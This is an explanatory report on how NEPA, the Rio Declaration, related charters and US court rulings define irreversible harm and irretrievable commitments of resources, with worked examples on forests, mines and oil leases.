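# How environmental and planning law defines irreversible harm and irretrievable commitments

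## What do the two legal phrases say, and where did they come from?

Environmental and planning law covers the decisions by which governments use land, water, minerals and wildlife, or let others use them. Most of these decisions can be reversed. A city that sets a parking charge too high can lower it the next year, and an agency that closes a trail can reopen it. But no later official can restore an ore body that a mining company has dug out and sold, or a species of fish whose only stream was drowned by a dam. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a felled forest that will regrow in two hundred years, or a wetland that engineers could rebuild at enormous cost. Since 1969, legislators and diplomats have written irreversibility into statutes and treaties as a test, so they or the courts have had to decide which decisions count as irreversible. This record interests people who think about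 advanced AI because some of them propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity avoids irrevocable choices while it works out what future it wants. Whoever oversaw that period would need a workable test of the same kind.

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to report "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, refers to "serious or irreversible damage". A commitment is an act by a decision-maker, such as an agency signing a lease it has no power to cancel, and it can be made before anyone breaks ground. Damage happens to the environment and can occur without any commitment, as when a tanker runs aground.

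### The American clause

Congress passed NEPA in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. Section 102(2)(C) applies to proposals for legislation and to other major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. For each of these the responsible official must write a "detailed statement", now known as an environmental impact statement: a public report on what the action would do to the environment and what the agency could do instead. The U.S. Congress, in the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), gave the statement five subjects:

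1. the environmental impact of the proposed action;
2. adverse effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead;
3. alternatives to the action;
4. how local, short-term uses of the environment bear on its long-term productivity;
5. "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that "would be involved in the proposed action should it be implemented".

Lawyers cite the last of these as clause (v). Congress did not define "irreversible", "irretrievable" or "resources". In ordinary English, "resources" could include steel, diesel and public money as well as ore and old trees. Agencies later wrote their own definitions and gave the two adjectives separate meanings.

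An earlier draft of NEPA's wording was stronger. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that NEPA created, traced the act to two bills in *NEPA — Reform in Government Decisionmaking* (1972). One reached the House on February 17, 1969, and the other reached the Senate a day later. The Senate bill, from Henry Jackson of Washington, at first dealt with research and a board of environmental advisers. After a hearing in April, senators added a declaration of national policy and a set of procedures. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs published the new text on July 9 in its report *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969). That text required the responsible official to make four findings, the fourth of which was that any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources "are warranted".

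The committee explained that this finding applied only to "significant" commitments that were irreversible and irretrievable "under conditions of known technology and reasonable economics", though the statute included neither limit. The first limit excluded small commitments. The second made irreversibility depend on what engineers could do at a reasonable cost, so a valley that someone could in theory drain and replant at enormous expense might still have qualified as lost.

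The committee called the section 102 procedures "action-forcing" because they would make agencies carry out the broad goals of section 101 in their daily work. Two of those goals bear on irreversibility. One is for each generation to act as a "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations". The other is an environment that "supports diversity and variety of individual choice", and the committee wrote that it had future generations in mind as well as present ones. The committee did not tie clause (v), on commitments, to either goal, but the link is easy to draw, since a commitment that nobody can undo takes a choice away from whoever comes later. The committee also complained that agencies acted, often with "irreversible consequences", before they knew enough about the effects, but it gave this as the reason for a part of the bill on environmental research, not for clause (v).

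In December a conference committee of the two houses settled the final wording. Its report, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), replaces the four findings with a detailed statement on five subjects and drops the words "are warranted". In their notes on this provision, the House managers restated the five subjects but gave no reason for the change. They did explain another cut. The Senate had wanted Congress to recognize an inalienable right to a healthful environment, but the House conferees doubted its legal scope and agreed only that each person "should enjoy" one. But the conferees also strengthened the bill by attaching the phrase "to the fullest extent possible" to the agencies' procedural duties and dropping a House provision that would have left every agency's existing responsibilities unchanged.

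The difference was large for clause (v). Under the July text, an official could have made the required finding only by honestly judging that an irreversible commitment was warranted. Because the official made that judgment, the requirement would have given no outsider a veto, but it would have required a justification. The enacted text requires the official only to describe the commitment.

Congress left that wording unchanged for more than fifty years, then amended it in June 2023 through the *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* (2023), a law mainly about the federal debt ceiling. In the mark-up of the amended section from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, clause (v) covers commitments of "Federal resources". Bella Spies and a co-author, in a legal commentary, interpret the added word as narrowing the requirement, so that agencies that used to identify all such commitments now need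 to identify only those of federal resources. The White House council's summary, *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA) Amendments to NEPA*, covers other changes to the statement, such as the restriction to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but omits this one.

If the narrow reading is right, an agency considering a federal permit for a private mine on private land would still have to describe the foreseeable loss of a rare plant, because that is an environmental effect. It would apparently no longer have to list the ore, which never belonged to the government. The Bipartisan Policy Center's mark-up of a later permitting bill, *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025), shows that the added word was still in the section in November 2025. But on December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a much larger revision of permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according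 to the National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. Anyone who needs the clause now in force should check it against that act.

### Principle 15, clause by clause

NEPA binds only the US federal government, whereas 178 states adopted the Rio Declaration and its 27 principles, according to *Review of implementation of Agenda 21 and the Rio Principles* (2011), a draft study for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Principle 15, which is two sentences long, contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against certain kinds of threat.

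The first sentence states the aim as "to protect the environment", without adding "of other states". *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of a Utrecht University study of precaution in international law, infers from this that the principle covers harm inside a state's own borders as well as harm abroad. States "shall" apply the precautionary approach widely. The word "shall" expresses an obligation, but a declaration, unlike a treaty, is not binding by itself.

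The sentence ends with "according to their capabilities". Reviewers for UN DESA criticized this phrase because they thought it left unclear how much any state must do and let a government avoid its obligations by claiming that it lacks the means. They wanted future agreements to remove the ambiguity and richer states to help those that really cannot cope. But the phrase can be defended, because a country with only a few ecologists cannot run the monitoring that Germany can, and a uniform duty would have required it to promise more than it could do.

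The second sentence applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A threat is enough, so nobody has to prove that the damage will happen. The word "or" means the damage doesn't have to be both serious and irreversible. Serious but repairable damage from an oil spill qualifies, and so, on a literal reading, does fairly small permanent damage.

Where such a threat exists, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing" measures. This rules out only one reason for inaction. *Third Leg of the Tripod* concedes that, strictly read, the wording still lets a government put off action on social or economic grounds. The chapter also takes "postponing" to include never acting, since a ban on delay presupposes that somebody ought to act. Some later drafters made this explicit. For example, the 2001 convention on fisheries in the South-East Atlantic refers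 to "postponing or failing to take" conservation measures.

The last qualification is that the measures must be "cost-effective", which in economics means that they reach a given result more cheaply than the alternatives. A cost-benefit test is stricter, because the result must also be worth more than it costs. The cheapest way to save a species may cost more than an economist would say the species is worth, but Principle 15, on its ordinary meaning, would not exclude it for that reason.

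The UN DESA reviewers also wrote that the precautionary approach relies on the proponent of an activity to prove that harm will not occur. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof. A text from ten years earlier comes closer to that idea.

### From the World Charter to the French constitution

The UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in October 1982 by 111 votes to one, with the United States against. Under paragraph 11, activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature "shall be avoided". Proponents of activities that pose a significant risk must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and if nobody fully understands the possible harm, the activity "should not proceed". The Charter was a nonbinding resolution, which may be why so many governments could accept it.

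Rio's wording comes more directly from Bergen, Norway, where ministers from the UN's European region, which includes the United States and Canada, issued a declaration in May 1990. They wrote that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not put off measures against environmental degradation because the science is not fully certain. Irreversibility, which the Charter had treated as a reason to stop an activity, became a reason not to delay protective measures, and the ministers added "serious" damage as an alternative. The Rio negotiators kept most of the Bergen sentence. They strengthened "should" to "shall", but they also inserted "cost-effective", added the words about capabilities, and changed Bergen's precautionary "principle" to an "approach".

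Governments at Rio also opened two treaties for signature, each with its own version, and France later wrote another into its constitution.

| Text | Threat that triggers it | Consequence | Limits on the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982), paragraph 11(a) | Likely irreversible damage to nature | Avoid the activity | None |
| Bergen declaration (1990) | Serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty should not delay measures | None |
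| Rio Declaration (1992), Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty shall not delay measures | Cost-effective; states act according to their capabilities |
| Climate convention (1992), Article 3(3) | Serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty should not delay measures | Policies should be cost-effective, at the lowest possible cost |
| Biodiversity convention (1992), preamble | Significant reduction or loss of biological diversity | Uncertainty should not delay measures | None |
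| French Environment Charter (2005), Article 5 | Damage that could affect the environment seriously and irreversibly | Authorities must assess the risk and take measures | Provisional and proportionate |

Unlike the other texts, the biodiversity convention does not use the word "irreversible" in this passage, even though extinction is the textbook case of irreversible loss. It refers instead to a "significant" reduction, which is an easier threshold to meet. The passage is also in the preamble, which guides how the treaty is read but creates no duties of its own.

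France, by contrast, requires damage to be both serious and irreversible. Its legislators put that wording in an environmental statute of 1995, and the Charter, which has constitutional rank, kept it. A disaster that France could clean up in ten years therefore falls outside Article 5, even if the damage is severe in the meantime. Article 5 has this narrow trigger, but it imposes a positive duty on public authorities, whereas Rio only stops states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

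### Disclosure, precaution and prohibition

Legislators attach very different consequences to irreversibility, and NEPA requires agencies to disclose it. The official consults other expert agencies, and the statement goes with their comments to the President, the White House council and the public before the agency decides. The agency may then make an irreversible commitment if it has described it properly.

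The duty had force because courts could issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop doing it. Opponents who found a gap in a statement could ask a judge to halt the project until the agency filled it. *Congress Passes BAAJA* (Foley & Lardner, 2026), a law firm's report, says that the December 2026 act describes NEPA as a procedure that results in an informational document, and bars courts from enjoining an authorization because of a NEPA violation. The project may therefore continue while the agency corrects its mistake. This is tolerable for an ordinary error, but a correction to an error about an irreversible commitment may come too late, for example after the trees have been cut down.

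Precaution goes further than disclosure because it affects the decision itself. It can allow a government to act, which helps the government when a company complains that a restriction lacks scientific proof, or require it to act, which helps citizens when the government does nothing. *Third Leg of the Tripod* argues that states have a right to act against significant harm on reasonable grounds for concern, and an obligation to act once the feared harm is serious or irreversible. The chapter's main evidence for the obligation is that most precautionary texts use "shall" or "must", and that most scholars agree. That wording shows what governments were willing to sign, but it is weaker evidence that they consider themselves bound where they have signed nothing. Courts have had to decide how much precaution the wording requires.

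Prohibition is the rarest consequence. The World Charter's "shall be avoided" is one example, but it has no legal force. The US Endangered Species Act contains a binding but temporary ban. While a federal agency consults wildlife officials about a protected species, neither the agency nor the company seeking the permit may make an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out reasonable alternatives. Congress took the phrase from NEPA, where it describes something agencies must report, and changed "and" to "or".

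## What makes a harm or a use of resources irreversible?

To apply any of these rules, an official has to decide which losses are irreversible. In one sense all of them are, because time runs in only one direction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives some examples in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get that afternoon of work back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will have the oil when they would otherwise have had it. A state can tear up a highway that it built in May, but it cannot go back and put the land to another use that May. Sunstein concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it. If we describe it narrowly enough, as this use of this land in this month, it is irreversible by definition.

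A definition can just as easily be too narrow. With unlimited time, energy and money, people could in principle undo the effects of almost any change, so a careless definition might cover nothing. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, a paper on the ethics of development projects, argue that a usable definition must avoid covering either everything or nothing. An agency that called every loss irreversible would fill its impact statement with trivial losses, while one that called no loss irreversible could have none to report.

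### Irreversible and irretrievable commitments

Agencies define NEPA's terms "irreversible" and "irretrievable" in their guidance and in individual impact statements. The Forest Service, which manages the national forests, moved most of its NEPA procedures into federal regulations in 2008 but left its explanatory guidance in Handbook 1909.15. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages other federal land, mostly in the West, explained the two terms in a draft land-use plan.

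BLM's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, a section of that plan, defines an irreversible commitment as a decision that limits the ability of future generations to use a resource, generally a nonrenewable one. Gravel mining is an example, since gravel does not renew itself in the ground "within a reasonable timeframe". An irretrievable commitment is a decision that causes a loss of production or use. An example is the decision to leave juniper untreated, since the tree spreads into sagebrush country and reduces the forage that grows there. The forage lost in the meantime cannot be recovered, but the decision is not irreversible, because BLM could treat the juniper later and the forage would grow again.

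New York City made almost the same distinction when it reviewed a zoning change for natural areas in the Bronx. The chapter *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources* in its final statement defines "irreversible" as "the loss of future options". The city applied the word mainly to minerals and cultural resources, but also to things that renew only over long periods, such as soil productivity. In its example of an irretrievable loss, a farmer loses a crop while the land is used temporarily for an event, but can plant again afterwards.

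Suppose the Forest Service is considering three uses for a tract of mountain forest. One company wants to dig an open-pit copper mine, another wants to build a ski area on slopes where the trees are young, and a third wants to fell the old growth, where some trees are four hundred years old. Under the agencies' definitions, the losses would be classified roughly as follows.

| Use | Loss | Class | Reason |
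|---|---|---|---|
| Open-pit mine | Copper ore | Irreversible | Nobody can renew the ore in the ground |
| Open-pit mine | Soil that washes away | Irreversible | New soil can take thousands of years to form |
| Open-pit mine | Timber growth while the mine operates | Irretrievable | Trees can grow again wherever the company saves and replaces the soil |
| Ski area | Timber growth on the ski runs | Irretrievable | The operator can remove the lifts and let the trees return |
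| Felling old growth | Wood | Irretrievable at most | A replanted stand will produce wood again within decades |
| Felling old growth | Ancient trees and the habitat they provide | Unclear | They would need centuries to return |

If the operator is careful, the ski area is an irretrievable commitment but not an irreversible one. Part of the loss becomes irreversible if bulldozers reshape the slope and rain carries off the soil.

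The felled old growth is harder to classify, because officials could in good faith define the resource as either wood or ancient forest. Wood is renewable, and BLM's plan lists forest products only under irretrievable commitments. An ancient forest is more like the soil in New York City's definition, which renews so slowly that its loss counts as irreversible.

### What a definition has to settle

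A definition that could settle the old-growth case would have to state what must be restored, by whom, how quickly and at what cost, and whether a substitute is acceptable. Scientists often leave these points open. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found 91 natural-science articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, and 74.7% of them gave no definition. The reviewers accept that specialists may share an unwritten definition, but a planner or judge who relies on such an article may not know it.

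Whether a harm is reversible depends on which state must be restored. The obvious target is the state of the place just before the change. Another is the state it would have reached by now without interference. Buhr and colleagues quote a climate study by Schwinger and others that uses this second target. The study simulates a period of excess carbon emissions, followed by the removal of the excess from the air, and counts part of the climate system as reversible if it then returns to the normal range of a simulation without the excess. Forty years after the operator leaves the ski slope, the young trees may look just as they did before the lifts arrived, which would meet the first target but not the second, because without the ski area they would have been much older.

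Either target assumes that the forest would have survived if people had left it alone. Pols and Romijn imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and that the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. One species will disappear whatever anyone does, so irreversibility is no reason to prefer either choice.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on how long recovery takes. In its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes longer than the damage took. The IPCC added that it was concerned with centuries to millennia. Without that note, the definition would cover a broken leg, which takes a second to break and months to heal. The sixth assessment instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest", which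 somebody has to choose.

Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Under the IPCC's newer definition, the ethical horizon can protect less than the political one, because felling four-hundred-year-old trees is irreversible over a hundred years but reversible over a thousand. Buhr and colleagues raise a similar worry about melting ice, which may return on a geological timescale, but too late for species that die out in the meantime. They also note that researchers may think in centuries when they call a change reversible, while land managers think in years or decades.

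Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, because people can often restore damaged land if they pay enough. The Senate committee that worked on NEPA had the same point in mind when it referred to "reasonable economics". But if "irreversible" means too expensive to reverse, what counts as irreversible depends partly on budgets and public support, as Buhr and colleagues point out. A government could then make damage irreversible by refusing to pay for repairs. A developer could also make damage look reversible by promising repairs that it never carries out.

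A definition also needs to specify whether recovery with human help counts. BLM calls the juniper problem reversible because crews could treat the trees. The IPCC considers only recovery "due to natural processes", so it might classify the same land as irreversibly changed if the sagebrush would not recover by itself.

**Who must be able to do it.** Pols and Romijn argue that a change is always irreversible *for* someone. Under their definition, a change is irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions:

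- the effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer;
- the party does not have, and cannot get, the means to undo them;
- the change destroys something that the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or creates something that the party has reason to consider to have no equivalent.

Pols and Romijn apply this to Tanzania, whose government has leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country will get the land back, but the farmers who work it now will be dead by then. Pols and Romijn call such a change "locally" irreversible, as opposed to a "universally" irreversible one, such as the death of a language, which all of humanity could not undo.

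This definition protects people whose losses a national average would hide. But a legislator who adopted it would have to say whose position counts, since almost any large project is irreversible for somebody. The reference to a lifetime is also much less clear for humanity than for a farmer, because nobody knows how long humanity will last.

**Whether a substitute counts.** If people value a thing only for what it does, something else that does the same job can replace it, but nothing can replace a thing they value for itself. Pols and Romijn give the example of the Eiffel Tower, which engineers could rebuild, though many people would not accept the copy as the original. They also distinguish a substitute from compensation. A loaf of bread might compensate someone for a lost glass of water, but it will not quench their thirst. On the tract, a plantation would be a good substitute for the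 old growth as a supply of wood but a poor one as a habitat.

New technology may change which harms count as irreversible. Buhr and colleagues mention that supporters of "de-extinction" claim they could one day bring back lost species. Even if they succeeded, people would have to decide whether an animal made in a laboratory belongs to the species that died out or is a substitute for it.

### Lost options and unique things

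Sunstein thinks environmentalists who stress irreversibility have two different ideas in mind. One, from economics, is the value of being able to choose later. The other, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique.

The economic idea of irreversibility draws heavily on a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They imagined a public authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authority can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but it cannot get the forest back after logging it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authority should count the lost option as a cost of logging.

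Suppose, for example, that logging a forest would earn $160 million and that the standing forest is worth either $50 million or $250 million, with equal probability. The expected value of the standing forest is $150 million, so an authority that had to decide today would log it. Now suppose that a one-year survey would reveal the true value. The authority would log and earn $160 million if the value was $50 million, and keep the forest if it was $250 million. The average of those two results is $205 million, $45 million more than logging today would earn. The authority should therefore wait if the survey and the delay together cost less than $45 million.

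Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value, called option value, to exist. The decision-maker must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, must expect to learn more with time, and must face at least one irreversible choice. The expectation of learning matters because there would be no reason to pay for the survey if it could not reveal anything.

The same reasoning can count against environmental protection. Economists call an investment irreversible if the investor cannot recover the money, and a power company that installs pollution controls usually cannot. Richard Posner, a judge, argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gases now would buy an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Other writers concluded that uncertainty was a reason to invest less, because the spending was irreversible too. Fisher thought the theory alone could not settle the question. Sunstein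 favors greater investment in emissions cuts, but he bases this on the likely size of the losses on each side.

The ethical idea of irreversibility, which is unrelated to waiting for information, concerns losses that nothing else can replace. When people call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible, they mean not only that the loss is large or that compensation would be expensive, but also that they valued the tigers in a different way from money. Sunstein notes that this does not make the tigers infinitely valuable. People who love their friends still will not spend unlimited sums to see them, and people who care about a species will pay only so much to save it. He admits that the idea is difficult to put into practice, because officials cannot use it to determine how much protection to provide.

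On the imaginary tract, the two ideas lead to different conclusions about the copper. Mining the ore now removes the option of waiting to see whether the price rises or the country needs the metal more in fifty years, but copper from another mine would work equally well, so nothing unique is lost. The conclusions are reversed for a fish that lives in only one stream on the tract, if biologists have studied it thoroughly and nobody expects to learn anything that would affect the decision. Waiting would then have no option value in Fisher's sense, but the agency would lose something irreplaceable by letting the fish die out.

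Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best and uniqueness fits extinction best. In *Irreversibility* (2010), he extends both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes some irreparable losses in similar terms, as those where nothing can restore the earlier situation, or restore it well enough. Courts, however, have their own test for irreparable harm.

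In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) finds three senses of the word in writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle: thermodynamic, medical and economic. He asks what kinds of thing each sense applies to, and whether it only describes them or also partly evaluates them.

"Irreversible" has different meanings in different fields, and not all of them imply harm. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible means that the two will not separate again, and is not judging whether the change is bad. A doctor who tells a patient that her hearing loss is irreversible is comparing her with a healthy person, and both of them regard the change as bad. An economist who calls the cost of a factory irreversible means that the owner cannot get the money back, even if the factory succeeds. Environmental writers who do not say which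 meaning they intend may go from a physical fact to a demand for protection without arguing that the change is harmful.

Buhr and colleagues found something similar in environmental science. In thermodynamics, they write, "irreversible" is a neutral term, but in research on environmental damage it usually both describes a change and implies that the change is bad. Of the 319 articles they examined that used the terms only in passing, about two-thirds did not specify what they meant, and 38% included a warning. The warnings may well have been justified, but readers could not tell from the word alone what would be lost or for how long.

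### Definitions that cover too much or too little

The term "irretrievable" is more obviously applied too broadly. In its draft plan, BLM counts grazing as an irretrievable commitment because wildlife cannot eat the forage that cattle have eaten. It also counts a ban on grazing as an irretrievable commitment of the forage. Since the agency must either allow grazing or ban it, every possible decision counts as an irretrievable commitment. New York City includes the building materials, energy and human effort that a new development would use. The city is right that these are unlikely to be recovered, but that is true of every building.

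Economists would call most of these losses opportunity costs, the benefits people give up when they choose one thing over another. If a law only requires disclosure, listing these losses makes the document needlessly longer and may distract readers from the serious ones. An agency could neither permit nor forbid grazing under a law that prohibited irretrievable losses, because either choice would give up some benefit.

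"Irreversible" can also cover too much. Sunstein's examples are the loss of a wisdom tooth and the loss of a very small forest with no wildlife. He argues that a permanent change justifies special precautions only if it is for the worse and is large enough. Some permanent changes are desirable. Pols and Romijn give the example of education, and Sunstein points out that people adopt constitutions partly to take some choices away from themselves.

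The French charter's "seriously and irreversibly" therefore fits Sunstein's argument better than Rio's "serious or irreversible". But he recognizes that if irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm more serious, a rule about irreversible harm is not very different from a rule about large harms, and there is less reason for a separate test.

A narrow definition can leave out too much. If "irreversible" meant that nobody could ever restore what was lost, it would cover extinction but not the old growth, and perhaps not even the eroded soil. A definition based on resources may also miss lasting changes to living systems. BLM acknowledges that some disturbances may cause a long-term shift in plant communities and that habitat damage may reduce species diversity, but it lists both only as irretrievable.

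The idea of using up a resource also doesn't fit harms that come from creating something. A nuclear power station uses uranium, which an agency could list as a committed resource, but the more worrying permanent result is the waste. An agency that followed BLM's definition would have to report the waste elsewhere, as an environmental effect. Pols and Romijn avoid this gap because their definition includes creating harmful things as well as destroying valuable ones.

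Some legislators have written narrower tests instead of using the general word "irreversible", such as criteria for a species' risk of extinction or for irreplaceable habitat. France legally defines reversibility for its planned underground nuclear waste store. Officials can apply such tests more consistently, but only to the kinds of loss that the drafters thought of.

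## When has an agency made a commitment it cannot take back?

Clause (v) of NEPA requires officials to describe irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources, but it sets no deadline. Describing a commitment is not much use once the agency has made it, so in the 1970s and 1980s federal judges concluded that the agency must finish its impact statement first. Courts then had to decide when an agency has made a commitment, in disputes over research budgets, oil leases, a whaling agreement and the marking of trees with paint. They mostly treated "irreversible and irretrievable" as a single test and ignored the distinction that agencies draw between the two words.

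Most of the rulings come from the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. Each covers an area called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the lower courts there. Montana and Wyoming are in different circuits, so the same kind of oil lease could need an impact statement in one state but not the other.

### Breeder reactors and coal mines

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was developing a breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The AEC was willing to write an environmental impact statement for each test plant but not for the whole program, because it thought nobody could yet describe the effects of an industry that did not exist. A group of scientists sued, and in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the AEC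 had to study the program as a whole.

Judge J. Skelly Wright recognized that a statement could come too early as well as too late. Officials who wrote it too early would have only guesses to put in it, and if they wrote it too late it could not influence the decision. He proposed four questions for finding the right moment:

- How likely is the technology to become commercial, and how soon?
- How much useful information is there about its effects and about the alternatives?
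- How far is the program making irretrievable commitments and closing off options as it goes on?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

The AEC had trouble arguing that the program's future effects could not be predicted, because it had already published an analysis of the program's costs and benefits up to 2020. If it could estimate the economic benefits of breeder reactors that far ahead, it could also estimate the waste they would produce.

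Wright's argument about commitments was mainly about money. The government was spending more than $100 million a year on the program. Research spending does not by itself damage the environment, and Congress can stop it in any year. But Wright thought that investment in a technology creates pressure to use it. Suppose a program will cost $10 billion and produce benefits of $8 billion. It is a bad investment, and a report that it will also do $1 billion of environmental damage makes it worse. If the same report arrives after the agency has spent $4 billion, it comes too late to stop the program. Finishing will cost another $6 billion and bring $7 billion in benefits, after subtracting the damage, so a sensible official would go ahead.

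Past spending made the breeder reactor program harder to cancel, but its cancellation suggests that this pressure has limits. In 1983 Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, although the government had already spent more than a billion dollars on it.

The D.C. Circuit soon applied almost the same four questions to a dispute over coal mining. The Interior Department was considering mines on the northern Great Plains, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a single impact statement for the whole region. The Supreme Court rejected the four-question test in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Lewis Powell relied on the wording of section 102, which requires a statement in every "recommendation or report on proposals" for major federal actions. The department had not proposed a regional plan, so it did not have to prepare a regional statement.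 Powell wrote that judges had no authority to require a statement earlier by weighing factors of their own. He also worried that a balancing test would leave agencies unsure of their duties and involve courts in the agencies' daily work.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, disagreed on this point and defended the four questions. He argued that if judges had to wait for a formal proposal, they could act only after the agency had settled its plans, when the only remedy left would be to delay the project. Powell's rule is easier to apply, but it lets an agency avoid a regional study by never proposing a regional plan.

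*Kleppe* settled when an agency must first have a statement ready, but it did not allow an agency to carry out a proposal before studying it. Lower courts therefore kept using irreversible commitments to identify the latest date for a statement, though no longer the earliest. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality took the same approach in government-wide rules. Before making a final decision, agencies could not commit resources in a way that would prejudice their choice among alternatives.

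### The power to refuse

Oil companies usually acquire the right to drill on federal land in two steps. A company first leases a tract. If the geology looks promising, it later applies for a permit to drill a particular well. An agency could study the effects of drilling at either step. When it sells the lease, nobody knows where the wells will go or whether any will be drilled. By the time the company applies for a permit, the agency will know much more, but it may have given up the right to refuse when it sold the lease.

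The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), which concerned leases in the Palisades, a roadless area of 247,000 acres in Idaho and Wyoming. The Forest Service had written an environmental assessment, a shorter study used to decide whether effects are significant enough to require a full impact statement, and had concluded that leasing would have no significant effects. In the most sensitive places, the leases contained a "no surface occupancy" clause, which kept the company off the surface unless the government later gave specific approval. Elsewhere the company had to submit its plans, but the government could only attach reasonable conditions to them. The Sierra Club challenged the leases that lacked the clause.

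The court said the Interior Department could either prepare an impact statement before it sold the leases or keep the power to forbid all activity that disturbed the surface until it had done a proper study. It could not sell the right to drill and study the effects afterwards. A study at that stage might persuade officials to move an access road, but they would no longer have the power to keep the area free of roads.

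In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, which covers most of the far western states, applied the same test to more than 700 leases on 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana. The court held that the government did not need a full statement to sell leases that forbade all surface occupancy. It compared these leases to a right of first refusal, because the company would be first in line if the government ever allowed drilling but could not disturb the land in the meantime. If officials later wanted to lift the ban, they would have to comply with NEPA then. The other leases did require a full statement, because the government had kept only the power to regulate drilling on them, not to forbid it.

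Under the reasoning of these two courts, the wording of a lease largely determines when the study is due.

| What the lease provides | What officials can do when the company wants to drill | Has the government committed the land by signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms only | Attach reasonable conditions | Yes |
| No drilling in the nesting season | Keep rigs out for part of the year | Yes |
| No surface occupancy on half the tract | Refuse activity on that half | Yes, for the other half |
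| No surface occupancy anywhere on the tract | Refuse all surface activity | No |
| Standard terms, plus a right to forbid all drilling after further study | Refuse all surface activity | No |

This test is much easier to apply than Wright's four questions. A judge can read the lease to see whether the government may still refuse to allow drilling, without having to forecast the price of oil or guess how attached officials have become to a project. The test also lets the agency sell leases before studying every possible well site, as long as the buyers accept the risk that they may never be able to drill.

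But "cannot refuse" means only that the government cannot refuse without breaking its contract. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two companies had paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina. Congress then passed a law that delayed their plans, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money. The sea floor was untouched, so the commitment was physically reversible, but reversing it meant refunding the companies. Congress could have decided that protecting the coast was worth that amount, but an agency official who wants to refuse a drilling permit usually cannot spend that much.

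The test also assumes that officials who keep the power to refuse will be willing to use it. By the time a company applies to drill, it may have paid rent for years and hired local workers, and members of Congress may support it. Wright described this pressure, and a no-surface-occupancy clause does not remove it, but the clause does ensure that an official who resists the pressure has the legal power to refuse.

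### How likely must the drilling be?

The Tenth Circuit, which includes Wyoming and New Mexico, was more willing to allow leasing without a full statement. In *Park County Resource Council v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1987), local opponents challenged a lease on about 10,000 acres of the Shoshone National Forest in Wyoming. The government had written an environmental assessment for the lease and prepared a full statement only when the company proposed a well. The judges thought that was reasonable because few leases led to drilling, and the company needed further approval before it could disturb the land. A detailed study at the leasing stage would have described an oil field that would probably never exist.

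The disagreement is partly about how many leases to consider together. Suppose one lease in a hundred leads to a producing well. An official who looks at a single lease, as in *Park County*, can truthfully say that production is unlikely. With 700 leases, as in *Conner*, the probability that at least one will lead to production is 99.9%, if the chances are independent. An agency that examined each of the 700 leases separately could conclude every time that production was unlikely, even though production somewhere in the forest was almost certain.

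Twenty-two years later, the Tenth Circuit showed that *Park County* had not exempted all leases. In *New Mexico ex rel. Richardson v. Bureau of Land Management* (2009), the state and several environmental groups challenged gas leasing on Otero Mesa, a large area of desert grassland. BLM argued that it could wait to study particular sites until a company applied to drill. The court held that whether it could wait depended on the facts of each lease, and it ruled against BLM for two reasons. First, BLM could no longer prevent drilling on the parcel it had leased. Its rules at the time let it move a well by up to 200 meters or delay work for up to 60 days a year, but did not let it forbid drilling altogether under an ordinary lease. Second, drilling was foreseeable because companies had already explored nearby land and found gas. BLM therefore had to analyze the foreseeable effects before it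 sold the lease.

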